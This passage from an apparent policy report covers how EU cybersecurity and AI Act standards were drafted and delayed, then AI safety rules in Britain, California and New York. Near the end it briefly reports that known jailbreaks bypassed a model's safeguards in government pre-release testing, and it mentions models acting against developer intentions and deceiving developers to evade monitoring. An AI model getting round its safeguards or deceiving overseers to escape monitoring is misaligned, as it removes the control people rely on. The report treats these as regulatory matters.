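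Manufacturers will use EN 18031 to comply with the radio equipment rules only until 11 December 2027, when, as CAICT reports, the Cyber Resilience Act will replace those rules. The rules will have applied for about 28 months by then, while the committees and the Commission needed about 30 months to get from the request to the listing. The committees are reusing much of the work in the new act's standards.

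### Requirements the Commission wrote for digital services

The NIS2 directive of December 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for organisations that society depends on, such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. Member states write most of the detail into national law. But a cloud provider may serve customers in all 27 countries, so legislators told the Commission to write one set of technical requirements for certain digital services by 17 October 2024.

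The Commission published its draft on 27 June 2024. ECSO (2024), a European cybersecurity association, collected its members' comments on the draft. The Commission adopted the final text, Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, on the day of its deadline, less than four months after the draft. The regulation took effect on 7 November. It covers cloud and data-centre providers, companies that manage other firms' IT, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several services that keep the internet running (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*).

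The European Commission could work quickly because it drew on existing standards and specifications. It names four of its sources: ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, which are international standards for managing information security; an ETSI standard for services such as electronic signatures; and a European specification for cloud services. Private committees had therefore done much of the technical work, and the Commission chose what to make compulsory.

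The annex has 13 headings, including access control, cryptography and business continuity, and its structure is close to that of ISO/IEC 27001. Under most headings it lists the policies and procedures firms need, without setting technical values. For example, the first section of the European Commission's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) requires a security policy that is "appropriate to" the firm's business strategy. A small web host and a global cloud company can both comply, but "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as it is in the AI Act. The rules on reporting incidents are more precise. For instance, a firm must report any incident that causes it a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

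Rules based on established standards can still be out of date. The annex requires firms to change login credentials at set intervals, seven years after NIST advised against routine password changes. Firms can choose the interval, so the damage may be small, but they can't ignore an outdated requirement as easily as outdated guidance.

The consultation led the Commission to make some changes before adoption. It gave more weight to proportionality and revised its definitions of a significant incident, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *NIS 2 Updates*. Smaller firms that cannot meet a requirement because of their size may use other measures with the same purpose, according to datenschutz notizen's *Enhancing Cybersecurity in the EU*.

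The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, then had to explain the text. It published a draft, *Implementing Guidance* (2024), in October 2024 and accepted comments until January 2025. The final version, *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025), suggests how firms can carry out each requirement and what evidence they can show an auditor. It came out in June 2025, seven months after the regulation took effect, and until then firms had only the draft.

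National governments were slower than the Commission. They had the same October deadline to put NIS2 into national law, but in November 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states for failing to do so fully. In those countries, the technical detail was ready before the national law that regulators needed to enforce it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act of October 2024 covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main requirements, on secure design and fixing flaws throughout a product's life, apply from 11 December 2027.

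In February 2025 the Commission requested 41 standards, 15 of them general and 26 for particular products such as browsers, routers and smart locks. The standards bodies are writing the 26 as 31 separate documents, according to CRA Guide, an online reference that reproduces the Commission's answers to common questions.

The standards bodies accepted the request in April 2025. In CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they promised to deliver the standards at least a year before the act applied. But the Commission's timetable already made this unlikely for 13 of the 41 standards, which were due only six weeks before the main requirements applied.

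Some of the earlier deadlines have since moved. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (July 2026) proposed two more months for the standards due in 2026, citing "procedural and technical complexities". *Where the CRA stands today* (2026), on the website cyberresilienceact.eu, states that the Commission never formally adopted this draft. However, IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* identifies a decision of 10 November 2026 that extended the deadlines by three months in all. The table shows the effect.

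| Group of standards | Number | Original deadline | Deadline after the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles and the handling of security flaws | 2 | 30 August 2026 | End of November 2026 |
| Particular types of product | 26 | 30 October 2026 | End of January 2027 |
| Other general security requirements | 13 | 30 October 2027 | Unchanged |

If the committees use all the extra time, manufacturers will have less than eleven months between the delivery of the product standards and the start of the main duties. The Commission still has to check and list each standard within that time.

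By early December 2026 the committees had finished two documents, a vocabulary and a set of general principles, which together cover one of the 41 items. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* calls the 18 November publication an important milestone. IBF Solutions reports that there are no plans to list the document on principles in the Official Journal, so following it would give no presumption of conformity. No standard for the act had been listed by November.

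Other standards are close to completion. In August 2026, ETSI began the approval procedure for 17 product standards (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The same month, the committee responsible for the standard on handling security flaws sent its text to the Commission (Applus+ Laboratories, *CRA requirements standards mapping*). The committee working on the 13 other general requirements has not yet completed a public consultation.

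The committees can reuse only some existing work. IEC 62443, an established international series for industrial systems, supplies much of the content for some product standards, but the Commission is unlikely to list the series itself. The Commission also told its experts in June that existing standards for digital certificates, written for another EU law, were not sufficient for this one.

A missing standard matters most for 19 of the 26 product types, including browsers, password managers and home routers. Their makers may assess their own products only if they apply a listed standard, a common specification or a European certification scheme that covers the requirements. Otherwise they probably need a notified body to do the assessment, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). A late standard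 could therefore send many firms to the same few assessors just before the deadline.

The assessors face a similar problem, because authorities usually judge their competence against standards too. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), officials suggested alternative ways to accredit assessors where standards were missing. Participants warned that competition for notified bodies could intensify.

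The Commission has filled part of the gap with guidance. It published answers to common questions in December 2025, consulted on draft guidance in March and April 2026, and released the guidance on 27 July. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance contains more than 80 pages of examples, use cases and flowcharts. It is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities and notified bodies to use it to interpret the act consistently. ENISA has also published advice on subjects such as installing software components safely.

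Much of the discussion about the guidance concerned scope, such as when a change to a product is large enough for it to count as a new one. Manufacturers need this information, but the committees still have to decide in the product standards how well a router must resist an attack.

The act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. The Commission must also not have listed a suitable standard or expect to list one soon. It has not used this power. Extending the deadlines gave the committees more time but also delayed when the Commission could cite a missed deadline as grounds for writing the specifications itself.

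The dates in the act itself have not changed. The reporting duty began on schedule, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Starting with this duty was sensible because a company can report an attack without a standard for secure design. By contrast, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, in part because the standards were not ready.

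### Speed, corrections and updates

The four cases began from different points, so their durations are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Time taken | Who drafted the detail | What needed correcting | How the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British device law | 7 months from draft to final code; about 6 years from draft code to binding duties | Government, with its cybersecurity agency | Little in the code itself, but only three points became law | Ministers can amend the duties by regulation; ETSI revises the standard |
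| Radio equipment | About 30 months from request to listing | CEN and CENELEC committees | Four restrictions on the finished standards | Committees revise the text, and the Commission lists it again |
| Digital services under NIS2 | 22 months from directive to adoption, less than 4 of them after the draft | The Commission, using existing standards | Proportionality and incident definitions, before adoption | The Commission adopts another implementing act; ENISA can revise its guidance alone |
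| Cyber Resilience Act | 21 months from request to the first published standard, with none listed | CEN, CENELEC and ETSI committees | Repeated comments on drafts, and later deadlines | Committees revise and the Commission relists; the Commission can revise its guidance alone |

The NIS2 regulation is the best evidence here that a government can write technical requirements on time. But the Commission mostly selected and adapted requirements for managing security, a subject with mature international standards. The committees writing product standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, must decide questions such as how a smart lock should resist tampering. If the Commission had to write those standards itself, it would face the shortage of experts that Orgalim described.

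Britain's experience suggests that regulators can also save time by making only a few clear duties compulsory. Its code was ready within months, and the British duties began more than a year before the EU's radio rules. The drawback is that the law omits ten of the code's 13 points.

The Commission also changed how it handled standards between the two product laws. It restricted EN 18031 after the committees had finished, too late for them to correct the text before the duties began. For the Cyber Resilience Act, it assesses drafts while the committees are still working, and by June 2026 some drafts had reached a second or third assessment. These assessments probably contribute to the delays, but they let the committees close gaps like the one on passwords before manufacturers start to rely on the text.

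All these texts may soon need updating. In May 2026 the Commission announced a plan to deal with frontier AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. As attackers gain such tools, a broad duty to fix flaws quickly will remain useful, but a standard that sets a fixed number of days for repairs might become too lenient. The Commission could recommend a shorter period in its guidance, but manufacturers that followed the old standard would still have the presumption of conformity until the Commission restricted or replaced the standard's listing.

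## 2021–2025: The AI Act's technical standards fall behind

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it followed earlier product laws and left the technical detail for high-risk AI systems to harmonised standards. In May 2023 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, then aimed for the end of 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 would have required makers of hiring tools and other listed high-risk systems to comply from August 2026, before the standards were expected.

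### Two missed deadlines

The Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Legislators kept them abstract so that the same text could apply to an exam-marking program and a medical scanner.

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The Commission prepared its request for standards while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. An early draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2022), dates from December 2022. The Commission adopted the request on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025.

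The committee had 23 months. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites a CEN figure of 28.5 months for the median time between a request and a finished standard, so the Commission was asking for faster work than usual on a subject with few precedents. The committee also had to draft for a law that was still changing, since the Act's final text appeared only in July 2024.

CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission in September 2024. In April 2025, they said the work would extend into 2026, according to Euronews (2025). On 23 June, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless replaced the first request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which was only ten weeks away and could not realistically be met. The Commission probably chose the date months earlier, because Kilian and colleagues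 already expected it in March. The new request matched the final Act but kept the same ten topics.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. In September 2025, the committee's secretariat briefed member states with slides, which the Council of the EU circulated as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The slides give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in the Commission's decision, and project the first standards for the second half of 2026.

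The Commission would then need several more months to check and list each standard. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, and CEN and CENELEC published the first finished standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

### Why the work was slow

More than 300 experts from over 20 member states work in JTC 21, according to Kilian and colleagues. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a total of over 1,000 across the committee's five working groups and the national standards bodies. They planned about 35 standards and related documents to cover the Commission's ten topics. The secretariat told member states that many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

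The committee works by consensus, and its members disagreed about basic matters. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), attributes much of the delay to the difficulty of agreeing which new documents to write and what each should cover. The disagreements lasted a long time. In November 2025, the committee's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat, reported that members had approved new scopes for two central drafts whose deadlines had already passed, one on accuracy and robustness and the other on logging, transparency and human oversight.

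The topics also depend on one another. Better data can make a system more accurate, but Kilian and colleagues point out that tuning a system only for accuracy may perpetuate bias. The working groups therefore could not settle their texts separately. The cybersecurity group, for example, had to align its draft with the other groups before sending it for review.

The Act's protection of fundamental rights made it harder to reuse existing international standards. JRC explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people the system affects. A company following an organisation-centred standard might treat the wrongful rejection of a job applicant as a lost recruit or a possible lawsuit, but the Act requires it to consider the harm to the applicant. The Commission's request therefore allows the committee to build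 on an international standard only if that standard's definitions and objectives are consistent with the Act. By contrast, the Commission could take most of the structure of its security rules for digital services from ISO/IEC 27001.

The JRC also expects the standards to be precise enough for an assessor to check compliance, but general enough to apply to many kinds of AI system. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) consider this combination hardly feasible. The requirements on accuracy and robustness illustrate the difficulty.

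### What an accuracy standard has to decide

In its request, the Commission defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, the share of correct answers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that someone has to make before calling a system accurate enough. Its main example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma.

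The developer first has to choose a measure. In an invented population of 10,000 people, 20 have melanoma, and three programs examine everyone.

| Program | Cancers found (of 20) | Healthy people flagged | Share of correct answers | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anyone | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0 |
| Flags readily | 18 | 500 | 95.0% | 0.07 |
| Flags rarely | 10 | 40 | 99.5% | 0.29 |

The useless program has the highest share of correct answers because almost everyone is healthy. Two other measures avoid this problem. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of cancers that the program finds, and precision is the share of flagged people who have cancer. The program that flags readily has a recall of 90% but a precision of 3.5%. The one that flags rarely has a recall of 50% and a precision of 20%.

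The second choice is how to balance such measures. The F1-score in the table combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, and is a special case of a more general formula:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

A higher β gives more weight to recall, and F1 sets β at 1. The program that misses ten cancers has a higher F1 score than the one that misses two. The ranking reverses only when β exceeds about 5.2, a number few people could have guessed from their view of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that such combined scores make it hard for an outsider to see which errors the developer was willing to accept. A standard could require developers to report recall and precision separately, but somebody would still have to decide the acceptable level of each.

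The third choice concerns the test data. A developer can include enough women and enough people with dark skin in the test, yet still have very few dark-skinned women. If the test contains 20 such women with melanoma and the program finds every case, its true miss rate for them could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The result may also exaggerate how well the program will do with new patients if photographs of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data.

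Finally, the developer needs a pass mark, which depends on how a hospital will use the program. If the program replaces yearly examinations by a dermatologist, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform dermatologists. If it only helps family doctors decide whom to refer, a lower score may be enough.

They expect the European standard to set a procedure for making these choices and leave the choices themselves to developers. The JRC also doubts that a standard can set measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. The Commission set them for HIV tests, which all had the same purpose, but the AI committee has to cover cancer detection and job applications in the same document.

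A procedural standard would still be useful. If it required developers to report recall separately, the results for the program that never flags anyone would show zero recall alongside 99.8% accuracy. But a developer could follow the procedure, document a poor choice of threshold and still gain the presumption of conformity.

### What a robustness standard has to decide

A robust system continues to work when conditions change. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this definition is too vague to test until the developer has specified which aspect of performance must remain stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and how large a drop in performance is tolerable.

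They compare two published studies of similarly designed AI systems for medical images. Both research teams measured how well the software distinguished diseased from healthy images before and after a disturbance. One system looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples. Its developers worried about deliberate tampering, so they tried six methods of altering an image to fool the software, each at three strengths. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones to find out whether it would work for a different population.

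A developer could not substitute one test for the other, because the tuberculosis software might resist tampering and still fail on American patients. Either test would satisfy a standard that required only "a robustness test". Requiring both would impose costs on developers for whom one of the risks is remote.

By 2025, CEN and CENELEC had adopted only one international document on robustness, an overview of methods for neural networks. A planned addition is expected to cover deliberate attacks and changes in data, but Tamponi and colleagues doubt that it will be detailed enough for different sectors.

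One proposal combines a general standard of shared principles, more detailed standards for each sector, and an online repository where developers could suggest new tests between official revisions. The repository could keep up with the technology better than a standard could, but its entries would be only informative, so following them would give no presumption of conformity. The sector standards would also need many of the same experts who were already behind schedule on the general standards.

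### The emergency measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC, which oversees their technical committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause would last until the requested standards had been through public consultation and the working groups had dealt with the comments.

The boards took a more controversial step in mid-October. Normally, a working group writes a draft, national members comment and vote on it in a public enquiry, the group revises it, and the members hold a formal vote on the final text. CEN and CENELEC decided that JTC 21 could skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They also asked it to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups for information and final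 comments. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

Several committee members objected. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and some drafters warned that the measures could undermine consensus and seriously harm standardisation. MLex reported in *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) that several key people involved opposed the decision. ETUC reports that the committee's chair took the concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the measures.

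CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. This fairly answers the complaint about the formal vote, since national members would already have voted once. It is less convincing as an answer to the complaint about the small drafting group, because a working group that receives a nearly finished text for "final comments" has much less influence than one that writes it. Wide participation also matters most in decisions about bias.

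Skipping the vote could also mean publishing a standard with faults that reviewers have already identified. If a draft passes the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC will deal with the comments in the next version, which the committee will start preparing immediately after publication. The Commission might then refuse to list the first version or list it with restrictions, as it did with the password clauses for radio equipment. Firms that adopted the first version might soon have to change their procedures again.

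The measures had produced little by October 2026, when only the quality-management standard had appeared. The responsible working group had unanimously agreed on its draft on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, so the small drafting group had not contributed to it. The working drafts on datasets and bias were not due until that December.

### Article 41 and the unused fallback

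The Commission can write common specifications for high-risk AI systems if the standards fail to arrive, but the European Commission's *Article 41*, the text on its AI Act website, sets three conditions:

1. The Commission has requested a harmonised standard for the requirement.
2. No standards body has accepted the request, the standards have missed the deadline, they do not deal adequately with fundamental rights, or they do not comply with the request.
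3. The Official Journal lists no harmonised standard covering the requirement, and the Commission does not expect to list one within a reasonable period.

The Commission met the first condition for high-risk systems in 2023, and the second was met when CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. The third is harder to judge because the Act does not define a "reasonable period". Kilian and colleagues, citing a German legal commentary, say that the Commission cannot use the power if it expects to list a standard within the time it would need to adopt an implementing act.

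In autumn 2025, this condition was harder to meet for some topics than for others. The international draft on logging was about to go to a three-month ballot, so a standard seemed reasonably close. The Commission had a better case for writing specifications on datasets and bias, because the committee did not yet have working drafts on those topics.

Article 41 covers general-purpose AI models but not the quality-management duty in Article 17. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models, so it had not met even Article 41's first condition.

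Before drafting a specification, the Commission must inform the member states' committee on standardisation that it considers the conditions met. While drafting, it must consult the Act's advisory forum, a group of outside stakeholders. A committee of member states then votes on the text and can block it by qualified majority.

As with medical devices, a provider that departs from the specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If a member state thinks the specification falls short of the Act's requirements, it can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission may amend the specification.

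The specification is also temporary. When the Commission lists a harmonised standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the corresponding parts of the specification. A firm that had built its tests around the specification might then have to compare them with the new standard and redo some.

Commission officials told EU lawmakers that they were not currently considering common specifications, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. One likely reason is that standards are not mandatory and providers can develop high-risk systems without them, as Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said earlier in Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (Euronews, April 2025). He added that the Commission might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers. This suggests that the Commission preferred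 non-binding help to a binding text.

Article 41 gave the Commission other reasons to hold back. If it had begun drafting in September 2025 and taken a year, it would have finished shortly before the standards were due, and its text might have been useful for less than a year. It would also have needed advice from many of the experts who were trying to finish the standards. These are inferences from the law and the timetable, but they make the decision understandable. The decision looks less sound in hindsight, because most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026 and a specification would have lasted longer than the Commission could have expected a year earlier.

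### What companies told researchers

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, in sectors including health care, finance, manufacturing and defence. They concluded in March 2025 that firms would have only about six months between the publication of the standards and the start of the duties, but would need at least twelve. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy website, estimates that a firm needs six to twelve months to implement one standard, and that compliance costs small and medium-sized firms about €200,000 a year or more.

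The implementation times are forecasts, perhaps informed by experience with other standards, because no harmonised standard for the AI Act existed at the time. Multiplying them by the 35 documents in the committee's programme would overstate the total, since a firm can work on several at once and won't need all of them. The JRC expects a small number of standards to contain the core requirements.

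The study's sponsors and sample also affect how its findings should be read. The German AI Association, an industry group, and the General Catalyst Institute, a venture-capital firm's policy institute, produced the study. Kilian sits on the association's board and runs CertifAI, an AI-testing company where Ebel also works. Jäck works for the institute. Two of the best-known participants were Helsing, a defence company, and Mistral, which develops general-purpose models. The Act largely excludes defence, and the requested standards do not cover the separate duties for general-purpose models.

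Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, heard from a wider range of people, including civil society organisations as well as companies that develop or use AI. They conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting between 38 and 55 minutes, and held a workshop with 15 participants. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study.

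Most participants supported the Act's aims. Companies complained about uncertainty, tight deadlines and repeated paperwork, while civil society groups warned against weakening people's rights in the name of simplification. Though they disagreed about much else, both groups wanted timely guidance and harmonised standards. Hacker and colleagues also recommended postponing the high-risk requirements.

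The study by Hacker and colleagues is not a fully independent confirmation of the first, because Kilian co-wrote both and the German AI Association gave the researchers of the second access to its networks. The researchers also chose participants to represent different viewpoints, so the study cannot show how common each problem is. Recording how long firms take to implement the quality-management standard, now that it is available, would provide better evidence on timing.

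### One attempt without harmonised standards

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) examined how far a developer could get without the missing standards. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is like a detailed questionnaire and covers six topics: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

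They applied it to software from an art installation that uses a camera to detect emotion in a viewer's face and changes the film accordingly. The original software was no longer under development, so the researchers rebuilt it. Their first version sorted faces into four emotions with an accuracy of 54%. Its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% that would result from rating all four emotions equally likely. The published accuracy figures had not shown this. The training images also had no labels for sex, race or age, so the researchers could not check whether the software worked equally well for different groups.

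They added labels and more images, and built a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that the new version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, the two topics they assessed.

The catalogue clearly helped them find and fix problems. But the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the improvement may not be exactly 14 percentage points. If the higher confidence figure comes from the same test as the accuracy figure, the new software is also about ten points overconfident.

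The fairness result shows how much a developer has to decide alone. The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was nearly 8 percentage points, which the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was only 46%. The researchers left this unresolved because they could not find more images and older people were not the installation's main audience, but they acknowledged that other uses would require a solution before certification. With no harmonised standard to settle the matter, another assessor could reasonably have failed the software on either figure.

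Autischer and colleagues say that their result does not show compliance with the Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the legal assessment procedure. Emotion recognition also belongs to the Act's biometric category, so once the duties apply, the provider would need a notified body to assess the system if there were no harmonised standard or common specification.

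### How well the drafts fit AI agents

When the committee began work, most commercial AI systems produced an answer for a person to use. An AI agent instead carries out a task through a series of actions, often using other software. A recruitment agent, for example, might search for candidates, write to them, rank their replies and book interviews.

The draft standards should apply to such an agent if its use is high-risk. The JRC says they should cover high-risk systems built on general-purpose models, but it also found that existing international standards did not address many generative AI systems. The more procedural drafts probably fit agents best. A company can use the same quality-management system for an agent as for a ranking tool, and can extend its risk assessment to the agent's actions. The logging standard could also work if it requires a record of which tools the agent used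 and what permissions it had.

The standards for accuracy and robustness fit agents less well. Common measures compare one answer with one correct answer, but an agent's errors can accumulate. An agent that takes 20 steps, with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, completes the whole task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), which a test of individual steps would miss. Tamponi and colleagues found that the robustness documents focus on neural networks as a single category and largely omit generative and general-purpose systems.

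Human oversight also works differently with agents. A recruiter can review a ranked list before rejecting anyone, but an agent might send 200 rejections before the recruiter checks its work. A useful standard would have to specify which actions need approval in advance and how quickly a person must be able to stop the agent.

The Commission did not add agents as a topic when it revised its request in June 2025, but it did require the standards to reflect the state of the art, which it defined as technology already accepted as good practice. There was little accepted practice for agents, so the committee had little to write down. ETUC reported in November 2025 that the international AI committee planned only to add terms for agents to its 2022 basic vocabulary. The pause on new projects also made it hard for JTC 21 to start a separate European standard.

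Some duties for agents fall outside the programme. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that an agent that produces text, images or audio for publication must mark the output so that other software can recognise it as artificial. The Commission's request does not cover this marking, and providers must find the technical details in a separate code of practice.

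## 2023–2026: AI safety rules in Britain, the United States and China

While the European committees were drafting technical standards, other governments also had to decide how to regulate AI without them. Britain asked its existing regulators to apply broad principles. California and New York required large developers to write safety plans and follow them, and the White House accepted voluntary promises. China set numerical tests about six months after its first rules on generative AI took effect.

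### The argument for starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to regulate frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in use. In the paper, a principle is a broad duty and a rule is a detailed requirement, such as a fixed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities.

They want governments to start by imposing broad safety duties on frontier developers, having regulators and independent third parties watch closely how developers carry out those duties, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They say governments should then add rules as good practice emerges.

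Some requirements could be specific from the start, such as the categories of information that developers must report. Requirements to prevent misuse should stay abstract for longer because the methods of preventing it keep changing. Companies had mostly used human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that altering a model's internal representations might work better. A standards body could therefore require a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and let developers choose how to achieve it.

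Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions:

- A. The risks of frontier AI change quickly, and nobody understands them well.
- B. Many safety practices are new, so it is unclear which ones reduce risk enough.
- C. Developers are best placed to improve these practices, because they employ many of the leading researchers and have full access to their models.
- D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest, since competition pushes them to spend too little on safety.
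- E. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- F. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- G. Frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

They accept that a more detailed approach might be better if one of these is wrong. They also cite a precedent for the opposite order from American nuclear regulators, who started with concrete rules that their own experts had written and later modified them in line with broader principles.

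The three steps depend on one another. If a government imposes a broad duty but nobody competent checks how developers carry it out, the developers in effect judge themselves. Britain and the American authorities have so far taken only some of the steps.

### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. The government asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had, and created no new regulator or legal duty.

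In February 2024 ministers asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April, and offered £10 million to improve their expertise. A House of Commons committee called the sum clearly insufficient. The plans mostly explained how existing law covered the principles. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, matched each principle to duties already in its rulebook, and in 2025 it said it did not plan extra rules for AI. The medicines regulator started AI Airlock, a scheme in which makers of AI medical devices work through regulatory problems under its supervision.

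Snap added a chatbot, My AI, to its messaging app in 2023. That October Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, particularly children's. Snap revised its assessment, and the office accepted the new version in May 2024. The office had identified a weak assessment without a technical standard for chatbots. But it relied on data-protection law, which already required a written assessment, and people had been using the chatbot for over a year by the time it closed the case.

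In the white paper, the government said it expected Parliament to eventually require regulators to take the principles into account. The Labour government elected in July 2024 instead promised a law for developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced one by the end of 2025, and the principles were still not binding.

Britain did more to build expertise. The AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests frontier models with the developers' permission. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American team found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Neither institute could require Anthropic to act on this finding.

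### Safety plans in California and New York

Two American states imposed legal duties. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law. It applies from 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which compared the bills while legislators were still debating them, saw a shift from liability towards transparency after an earlier California bill failed.

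SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the developer's internal use of them.

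The developer must then follow its own framework, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours, and assigns an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

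California requires a developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but does not choose any technical standard itself. This wording covers new standards without an amendment. However, a company that follows a standard gains no presumption of conformity, and one that makes little use of standards can comply by describing that approach. HHS's proposal on passwords, which refers to "authoritative" sources without naming them, leaves organisations a similar choice.

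Under California's law, a developer writes its own framework, as a company does with the FDA's change control plans for AI devices, but the state has nobody to decide whether the framework is good enough. The law prohibits developers from making false statements about their frameworks or failing to follow them, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less or writing vaguely.

An early dispute about SB 53 concerned ambiguous wording in OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own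 for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the office would not say whether it was investigating. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, but the state cannot enforce it before January 2027.

Congress could still override both laws. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, warns that a federal draft from that year could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The draft also uses different definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would count safety incidents even if nobody was harmed, but would exclude cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

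### The White House accord

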